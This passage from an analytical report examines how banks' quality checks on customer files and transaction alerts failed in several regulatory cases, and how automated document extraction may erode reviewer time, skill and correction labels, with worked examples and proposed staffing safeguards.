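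The team did review this file, so restoring the policy of checking every application would not have helped. Reviewers who catch 70% of the false business descriptions in a quarter of files will find 17.5% of the total, which is more than they would find by reviewing every file without checking whether the description is true, since that would find none.

The FCA gives no failure rate for the team's work. The nearest figure comes from 2017, when Santander compared its industry codes for 51,600 business customers with those at Companies House and found that 38%, or about 19,600, did not match. Santander used its own list of codes, so some mismatches may have been different labels for the same type of business.

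Managers had been warned about the wider problem. Internal auditors reported in December 2012 that the bank's money-laundering controls were insufficient, and in September 2013 the FCA told it that its risk assessments of these customers were significantly inadequate. Santander spent heavily on improvements between 2014 and 2016, but concluded in 2017 that they had not fixed the underlying weaknesses. It ended the outsourcing and began rebuilding its processes. The FCA fined it £107.8 million in December 2022. The fine covered failings in opening, monitoring and closing accounts, so its size doesn't show how much harm the quality review caused.

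### Coinbase's contractors

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* of January 2023, a settlement with the cryptocurrency platform Coinbase, gives failure rates for outside contractors' work on transaction alerts, not on due diligence files. Monitoring software raises an alert when a transaction looks unusual, and an analyst then decides whether to clear it or treat it as suspicious.

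By the end of 2021 Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, and it hired over 1,000 outside contractors to clear them.

| 2022 | Events |
|---|---|
| January and February | Coinbase's training was unsuited to so many contractors, and it did not adequately track attendance. It initially had no system for auditing the contractors' own quality control. |
| March | Coinbase's quality assurance found serious problems in some contractors' work. |
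| April | Coinbase told the department that it had resolved the backlog. |
| May | Coinbase hired an audit firm to check three contractors, which together had cleared about 73,000 alerts. |
| July | The audit firm reported that, based on its samples, more than half of those alerts failed. Coinbase then told the department about the problems. |

The three contractors were almost certainly firms, although the department never says so outright. One of them cleared about 41,000 alerts, and a single person working full time from January to the end of April would have had to clear about one a minute to do that. The department also refers to "contractor organizations" when it discusses their quality control.

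| Contractor | Alerts cleared | Share of sample that failed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 11,000 | 96% of 186 alerts of one kind | Coinbase decided in July to review them all again |
| B | About 41,000 | 73% of a sample of one kind | Coinbase decided in August to review them all again |
| C | About 21,000, by subtraction | No separate figure | The department mentions no second review |

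If the 186 alerts were a random sample, the failure rate for that kind of alert was probably between 92% and 98%. The department doesn't say how many of the contractor's 11,000 alerts were of that kind, so the rate can't be applied to all of them. It also doesn't define a failure, which might be anything from poor notes on a correct decision to clearing a money launderer. The department did find suspicious conduct that Coinbase had initially missed because of the backlog, including possible money laundering and drug trafficking.

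Coinbase could probably have found the problem much sooner by checking very small samples. If half of a contractor's work is faulty, a random sample of 20 alerts will include at least five failures 99% of the time. Checking 20 alerts from each contractor in its first week would have taken little effort, and Coinbase could have stopped sending alerts to those that did badly.

The New York State Department of Financial Services also criticised Coinbase's due diligence files. Retail customers' files had historically contained little more than a copy of a photo ID, and staff overlooked information that was clearly wrong or incomplete. Coinbase had no quality assurance for its customer risk ratings until September 2021.

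In spring 2021, a person opened a Coinbase account in a company's name without the company's permission or the identity documents that Coinbase's policy required. The person then moved more than $150 million of the company's money through the account in a day, though investigators later recovered the funds. A simple test for missing documents might have stopped this fraud, so it is still worth checking that files are complete.

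Coinbase agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, spend another $50 million on compliance within two years and keep an independent monitor for at least one more year. Like Santander's, the penalty covered much more than quality assurance.

### Monzo's procedures and alerts

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) to Monzo, a UK app-based bank, mainly covers October 2018 to August 2020, when the FCA required the bank to appoint an outside expert to review its controls. The expert's samples were small.

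| Sample | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer files | 30 | None recorded the purpose of the account or its expected activity |
| Files of higher-risk customers | 14 | None showed any enhanced due diligence |
| Alerts that staff had not escalated | 30 | The expert disagreed with 14 decisions |

Although the sample was small, all 30 files failed, so if the expert chose them at random, at least 90% of Monzo's files probably had the same gap. Monzo's procedures did not require staff to collect the missing information, so quality assurance that compared files with those procedures would have passed all 30. A lender that extracts data with a model can make the same mistake by leaving a required field off the list it gives the model. Checking a sample of the extracted values won't reveal the gap.

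In five of the 14 disputed alerts, staff had closed the alert as "undecided" when the expert thought they could have reached a decision. In eight others, staff had not considered the alert adequately and could have escalated it. These eight more serious errors make up 27% of the sample, with a plausible range of 14% to 44%.

Part of the cause was that Monzo's software did not show reviewers which transaction had triggered an alert, so they had to work it out themselves. In seven of the 20 alerts that the software had generated, the reviewer's decision did not address the triggering transaction.

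Consultants whom Monzo hired in late 2019 found that the bank did little to check the reasons staff gave for judging transactions suspicious or not. In October 2020, Monzo found that it did no quality assurance on its manual checks of whether new applicants were already customers. By then, the outside expert had identified 4,213 active customers who had joined more than once. Two customers had active accounts even though Monzo had previously removed them over financial crime concerns.

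Monzo's managers knew about the missing customer information long before the expert arrived. The FCA had raised it in December 2017, and it appeared again in internal reports in 2018 and 2019, one of which described it as a regulatory breach. Monzo still collected no information about the purpose of accounts before August 2020. The internal checks had found the fault, but nobody with the power to change the procedure did so.

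In August 2020 the FCA barred Monzo from opening accounts for high-risk customers. Monzo then had to test whether its new controls complied with the restriction, but some of the staff responsible for testing did not know that this was the controls' purpose. In February 2021 Monzo assured the FCA that it had found no systemic problem. By June 2022 it had opened 33,039 accounts in breach of the restriction and its related conditions. The FCA fined it £21.1 million.

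### Checks without independent evidence

A check that compares two things is useful only if they could differ. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) to Barclays UK contains a clear example, although it concerns how the bank opened an account rather than quality assurance of finished files. In January 2021 WealthTek, an investment firm, asked for an account to hold its clients' money. Barclays staff had to check that the industry code on the request matched the code in the customer's record and that the code was on an approved list.

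After a call with WealthTek, a manager had the code in the record changed from accounting to fund management. The request then passed, but staff had in effect checked the new code against itself. The FCA's public register showed that WealthTek was not allowed to hold client money, but Barclays' procedure did not require anyone to check it. Clients paid about £34 million into the account. A bank could repeat this circular check by comparing a model's extracted value with a customer record that the same extraction filled in.

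Monzo's address field had a similar weakness. Its software accepted only UK postcodes, but for most of the period the bank did not verify addresses, so customers could enter Buckingham Palace or 10 Downing Street. The FCA acknowledges that guidance at the time did not require verification. But Monzo's policy was to serve only UK residents, and a postcode check could not establish that a customer lived in the UK.

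Checks that depend on a customer's risk rating can also miss the files that most need checking. At Santander, staff verified what a business did only if its rating was already above standard, so a money transmitter that described itself as a translator avoided the check. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) to Nationwide, a UK building society, describes the same problem with later reviews. In 2020 Nationwide rated only about 2,000 of its 18 million customers as high risk, and it did not carry out the periodic reviews its policy required for the rest. After improving its risk assessment, it identified more than 18,000 additional customers as potentially high risk.

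Nationwide's internal auditors also found problems with the transfer of data between systems, which had kept 44,957 accounts out of the risk assessment tool. Nationwide had added most of them by late 2019. Comparing the number of accounts in each system would have been an easy way to detect the gap, which nobody could have found by sampling the tool's output.

None of the regulators describes a quality assurance sample that left out high-risk files, but a bank that used ratings like these to choose its sample would leave out such files. A purely random sample wouldn't solve this, because if 18,000 of 18 million customers were wrongly rated, a sample of 1,000 files would contain about one of them. Selecting files whose documents contradict each other, as those of Santander's translation business customer did, should find more.

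### The same file with a model reading it

None of these failures involved software that extracts values from documents, and all of them took place before May 2023, so we can only infer how far they apply to language models. A model rarely leaves a field blank if the page contains an answer, so its files would probably pass a completeness check more often than those of Santander's local managers. That would make the check even less useful for finding wrong values.

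A model would probably extract "translation service" from the translation company's application correctly and with high confidence. Blind re-entry would confirm it, because the form did say that. But the bank could also have the model extract the company's business from every other document in the file and have software compare the answers. That comparison would have exposed the contradiction that two employees missed or ignored.

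Resolving Santander's 19,600 mismatched codes at five minutes each would take about 1,600 hours, or roughly a year for one employee. A large bank can afford that, but many of the mismatches might be harmless, and reviewers who clear one harmless mismatch after another may stop reading the papers. Converting both sets of codes to a common list first would remove some false alarms. The bank should also re-check a sample of the mismatches that reviewers clear.

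## What happens to review staffing, time and skill as automation grows

Blind re-entry, second readings and audit samples all take people's time, and banks buy extraction models partly to need fewer people. One worry is that the savings will gradually undo the checking:

- The model handles more values, and the bank cuts review posts to match.
- The number of documents then grows, or the values left for people become harder.
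- Reviewers have less time for each value and catch fewer errors.
- Staff lose practice, and too few people can do the work when the model fails.

No published study seems to follow a bank through all the changes in review staffing, time and skill as automation grows. Banks have released some figures on staffing, but most of the evidence on time pressure and skill comes from other occupations.

### How the time for each value shrinks

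Suppose the invented lender's reviewers take 20 seconds per value, less than the 30 seconds assumed in the cost rule. Checking the 40,000 values in the queue then takes 222 hours a month, the work of about one and a half full-time employees. If volume doubles to 80,000 values and staffing stays the same, reviewers have 10 seconds per value.

Improving the model can hide the problem. Suppose half the values in the review queue are easy and take 10 seconds each to check, while the other half are hard and take 30. The improved model reads the easy values well enough for them to be approved automatically. The lender assumes that half the queue needs half the staff, cuts the review team to 111 hours a month, and then doubles its lending.

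| Stage | Values in queue | Time needed per value | Hours needed | Hours available | Time available per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40,000 | 20 seconds | 222 | 222 | 20 seconds |
| Easy values leave | 20,000 | 30 seconds | 167 | 222 | 40 seconds |
| Lender halves the staff | 20,000 | 30 seconds | 167 | 111 | 20 seconds |
| Volume doubles | 40,000 | 30 seconds | 333 | 111 | 10 seconds |

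The queue is as long at the end as it was at the start, so a monthly report of queue length alone would show no change, even though the reviewers now have a third of the time they need.

A review team without enough time to check every value carefully can let values wait, as Coinbase did with alerts until its backlog passed 100,000, or it can hurry. Suppose a careful check takes 30 seconds and accepting a value without looking takes two. With an average of 10 seconds per value, a reviewer can check only 29% of values carefully. If the reviewer catches 70% of the errors in those values and none in the rest, the overall catch rate is 20%. Checking the most doubtful values first would raise that rate. Some reviewers would instead read everything faster, and nobody has published how many errors they would then miss on bank documents.

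### Lowering the threshold to clear the queue

A manager can also shrink the queue by lowering the confidence threshold, which is a single setting. The table compares the invented lender's current threshold with a lower one, assuming the same bell curves as before, a catch rate of 70% and 20 seconds per review.

| Measure | Current threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 80% | 90% |
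| Values reviewed | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Hours of review | 222 | 111 |
| Errors caught per hour | 10 | 16 |
| Errors left in the files | 1,760 | 2,180 |

The files contain 420 more errors, even though the review team appears to have improved because it clears its queue in half the time and finds more errors per hour. The change saves about $2,700 a month in review time at $24 an hour, but the additional errors cost $21,000 at $50 each.

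Lowering the threshold can still be the better choice for a lender that has only 111 hours. At the current threshold, reviewers would have 10 seconds per value, and they would have to catch at least 57% of errors at that speed to leave fewer errors than the lower threshold does. The lender should make that choice openly, with an estimate of the extra errors. It seems unwise to let the manager responsible for the deadline change the threshold alone.

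### What banks have reported

Citigroup has given one of the few public figures on document review itself. In April its head of technology said that a new system had cut the review of documents before the services division opens a US account by an hour, to 15 minutes (Bautzer, 2026, *Citigroup says AI helps speed account openings and systems upgrades*). That implies the review previously took about 75 minutes, but PYMNTS's *Citi Used AI to Shrink a 60-Minute Document Review to 15 Minutes* (2026) puts the earlier time at 60 minutes in its headline and "over an hour" in its text.

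Citigroup did not give Reuters an error rate or the number of reviewers. The system may have removed only searching and typing, which would be a pure gain, or staff may also be reading less of each document. Citigroup has a particular reason to find out, because two 2020 regulatory orders require it to fix inaccurate data.

*How ConnectOne Bank uses AI to save time on admin work* (Lucy, 2026) reports that at ConnectOne, a much smaller bank in New Jersey, time spent on document-related tasks fell by 60% over three months. The bank credits an AI agent from the software company nCino. This figure, too, measures time, not accuracy.

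JPMorgan has come closest to reporting volume and staffing together. At its investor day in May 2025, it said that 3,000 people had processed 155,000 know-your-customer files in 2022, and that it expected 20% fewer people to process 230,000 in 2025. Files per employee would rise from 52 a year to 96. If each employee works 1,800 hours a year, staff time per file would fall from about 35 hours to 19. But software now does part of the work, so the time available for checking each file may not have fallen.

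JPMorgan's later results cover broader groups of staff. JPMorganChase's *2026 Company Update* (2026) reports that operations and support functions shrank while client-facing roles grew, and that accounts per operations employee in the consumer bank rose by 6% in a year. In July the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that some units had shrunk by 30% to 40%, according to Cyber Daily's *AI eliminated 30–40% of staff in some JPMorgan units, says CEO* (2026). People Matters reports that he also said the bank had offered most of the affected workers other jobs. Neither report identifies those units as document review teams.

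Other announcements are plans. *AI's impact on operations has been brutally efficient* (Toulon, 2026) quotes JPMorgan's head of consumer banking, who, speaking about operations in May 2025, expected headcount to fall by about 10% over five years and thought the real cut would be larger. *Banks eye agentic AI to streamline KYC workflows* reports that JPMorgan also intends to shorten customer onboarding from as much as five days to less than a minute. If checking a value takes 20 seconds, a person could check at most two or three in that time, so any real human review would have to happen afterwards or only in selected cases.

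Standard Chartered plans to cut more than 15% of its back-office roles, or about 7,800 jobs, by 2030. Retail Banker International puts the current back-office staff at 52,271. Both it and The Next Web's *Standard Chartered will cut 7,800 back-office jobs to ‘the machines’ by 2030* (2026) include risk and compliance among the functions affected. Analytics Insight's *Standard Chartered to Cut Over 7,000 Jobs by 2030* lists human resources, corporate affairs and supply chain management, so it is unclear how many of the jobs, if any, involve checking customer files.

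Banks can also shrink a team without dismissing anyone. If 10% of a 20-person review team leaves each year and the bank replaces nobody, about 15 remain after three years, and none of them is new to the work. Crosman (2026), in *AI is starting to replace humans in operations, analyst jobs*, reported in July that banks were freezing hiring in some areas as they deployed more AI. JPMorgan rejects that description of its own policy, which it says discouraged managers from treating hiring as the automatic answer to a problem.

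Some evidence points the other way. *The biggest AI spenders are hiring more, too* (Crosman, 2026) reports that the companies that use AI the most are generally also hiring more people. In *From mild to wild* (Norman, 2026), an unnamed senior executive at one bank insisted that AI was having no material effect on jobs. The chief AI and data officer at BMO, the bank that built the LAVA document system, calls AI-related layoffs lazy (Crosman, 2026, *'It's lazy:' BMO's Milchanowski on AI-related layoffs*). None of this settles what happens to reviewers, because company-wide hiring can rise while a review team shrinks.

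### Quotas and hurried approvals

Operations centres often set targets for *handle time*, the average time an employee spends on one item. A reviewer can meet such a target by accepting more values without checking them.

The strongest evidence that less time leads to more approvals comes from patents. The US patent office gives its examiners a set amount of time per application and reduces it when it promotes them. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through these promotions. With less time, the examiners searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents. An examiner has to justify a refusal, much as a reviewer has to type a correction, so approving is quicker in both jobs. But examiners have hours for each application, and the effect may be much larger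 or smaller for reviewers who have seconds.

The best-known case of very fast review is at the US health insurer Cigna. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's software flagged claims where the test did not match an approved diagnosis, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time to read a medical file.

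Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It said that the process speeds up payment for routine tests, that the software only matches codes and uses no AI, and that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they take place after treatment. These replies concern the purpose and effects of the process and don't show that the doctors examined the claims individually. The case also doesn't show that a quota caused the speed of the reviews, since Cigna designed the process for batches.

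A second ProPublica and Capitol Forum investigation, in 2024, deals directly with quotas. Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, described a dashboard that ranked medical directors by how quickly they handled cases. Nurses prepared the cases, and Day said she took longer because she checked their work and found mistakes. She said managers threatened to fire her for being slow. Cigna said it does not allow its doctors to rubber-stamp a nurse's recommendation and expects thorough, independent reviews. This is one employee's account, but a handle-time target could plausibly penalise checkers who find errors in this way.

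A lender that measures speed should therefore report each reviewer's catch rate on planted errors beside it.

### Whether people lose skill they don't use

In the classic paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the control of industrial plants, argued that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people. In Bainbridge's account, an operator who mostly watches a machine gets out of practice, but has to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also warned that the first generation of supervisors relies on skills it learned by doing the work manually, experience that their successors will not have.

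*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a 2025 study from Poland by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, measured something close to this. It examined four centres that had started using AI to point out possible growths during colonoscopies. Doctors there still performed some colonoscopies without AI, and the study compared the detection rate in these with the rate in the three months before AI was introduced. The detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer.

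| Colonoscopies without AI | Patients | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before the centres introduced AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After the centres introduced AI | 648 | 22.4% |

The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the study was observational, and the patients or the doctors' working conditions may have changed between the two periods. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so hurry or tiredness could account for some of the fall. A bank that introduced a model and raised its volume at the same time would also have difficulty telling whether its reviewers had lost skill or had less time for each check.

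Some skills last better than others without practice. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. If document review is similar, reviewers will still tell a 2 from a 7 after years of confirming values, but they may become worse at deciding whether a bonus counts as regular income or noticing that two documents contradict each other. A model's remaining errors are likely to involve such judgements.

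New staff may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The AI group was not significantly faster, and it averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the other group. Random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause than the colonoscopy study, but the experiment covers only a first encounter with a task.

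The claim that automation erodes skill in data extraction so far rests only on argument. Macnamara, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, a 2026 commentary on extracting data from published studies, suggests that relying on AI may weaken people's skills even when they work without it, and so make them worse at finding its errors. She also cites research in which people with more expertise relied less on decision aids. If that holds for reviewers, losing skill would also worsen automation bias.

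### Staff who move to harder work

The opposing view is that automation removes the dull part of the job and gives people more practice at the difficult part. A reviewer who sees only contradictory or unclear documents uses judgement all day. A larger share of the values extracted from these documents is wrong, which should also help the reviewer stay alert. The US bank BNY describes its operations staff in these terms. According to Toulon, its "digital employees", AI systems with defined roles, now do tasks such as validating payment instructions, and the people who used to do those tasks act as trainers.

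There is good evidence that some people learn from AI assistance. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied about 5,000 customer support agents whose software suggested replies. During software outages, agents who had used it still handled customers faster than before they had it, apparently because they had learned from the suggestions. But a suggested reply shows how a good colleague would solve the problem, whereas an extracted figure of $4,200 doesn't show a reviewer how to read a payslip.

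A smaller team may also be better at first. Suppose four reviewers have catch rates of 60%, 65%, 75% and 80%, an average of 70%. If the lender keeps the best two, the average rises to 77.5%. But the lender will have trouble when those two leave if it has hired nobody to learn from them. Fortune (2026) quotes a warning about this problem, that "senior judgment cannot be manufactured laterally."

Whether the remaining document reviewers keep their skill probably depends on how they spend their time. Reading difficult files in full is likely to maintain it, but confirming the same number of values at twice the speed gives them little practice at anything else.

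### Fewer corrections to learn from

Reviewers' decisions also supply the labels that a lender uses to recalibrate its confidence scores, so the lender gets fewer labels as automation grows. This is a particular problem for rare documents. A five-field form that arrives ten times a month provides 50 values. If reviewers check 20% of them, the lender gets ten labels a month and needs about 16 months to collect the 165 that Kumar suggests for recalibration. If reviewers check only 5%, it needs five and a half years, by which time the form or the model will probably have changed.

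Hurried reviewers also produce worse labels. Take a group of queued values of which 92% are correct, and suppose that reviewers never change a correct value. The share that the records show as correct depends on how many errors the reviewers catch:

| Catch rate | Correct according to the records | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92.0% | 92% |
| 70% | 94.4% | 92% |
| 60% | 95.2% | 92% |

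If the lender recalibrates its scores on these records and approves everything above 0.95, a fall in the reviewers' catch rate from 70% to 60% moves the whole group into the auto-approved tier. The lender would then use values with an 8% error rate without review, so no new corrections would reveal the mistake.

OCBC avoids the shortage of labels in its know-your-customer checks because analysts there confirm or correct every field. A lender that auto-approves some values needs labels from a random sample that somebody reads without seeing the model's values. Reading 500 auto-approved values a month takes about four hours at 30 seconds each, but at an error rate of 0.5%, the sample contains only two or three errors. That is enough to notice a sudden deterioration over a few months, but training a classifier to recognize errors would take many more examples. As extraction improves, reviewers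 have to read more values to find each error.

### Safeguards and whether anyone has tested them

A lender can set minimum staffing by multiplying the number of values to review by the time it takes to review each one carefully. It should measure that time again whenever easy values leave the queue. In the worked example, this method would have required 167 hours of review after the improvement instead of 111, and 333 hours once volume doubled.

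The minimum also has to allow for the model failing. At the doubled volume, reading all 400,000 values by hand at 20 seconds each would take 2,222 hours, so a team with 111 hours a month would need 20 months to read one month's files. Reading only the five most important fields in each file would still take 278 hours. The lender would have to borrow people from elsewhere who can still read the documents, or temporarily stop accepting applications.

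There seems to be no published test of minimum staffing for document review, but the idea has been tested in hospitals. McHugh, Aiken and colleagues (2021) compared 27 Queensland hospitals that had to meet a minimum ratio of nurses to patients with 28 that did not. After the rule took effect, death rates fell in the hospitals it covered but not in the others. Nursing is very different work, and the hospitals were not chosen at random, but the study shows that such a rule can be evaluated.

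Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise in a simulator. A reviewer could likewise read some complete files each week with the model's values hidden. The lender already needs blind readings to label its samples, and this practice can supply some of them, although US mortgage rules require people independent of production to do the formal audit. The files should include difficult definitions and contradictory documents, since the pilots' results suggest that judgement fades before simple reading does. None of the studies above tested whether regular unaided work prevents the loss of skill.

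The lender could also tie staffing to measured catch rates by planting known errors in the queue every month and forbidding managers to cut posts, raise speed targets or lower the threshold while the catch rate was below an agreed level. With about 170 planted errors a month, it would have about a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 60%. Reviewing them would take less than an hour in total at 20 seconds each. Airports use planted images to decide which screeners need more training, but no published study appears to have used catch rates to set the number of staff.

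A bank could test the effect of speed on accuracy more easily than any other part of the sequence. It could randomly assign batches of values to a pace of 10, 20 or 30 seconds and count how many planted errors its reviewers catch at each. About 360 planted errors per pace would be enough to distinguish a 70% catch rate from a 60% one. Before cutting staff, the bank would then know how many errors the cut would add.
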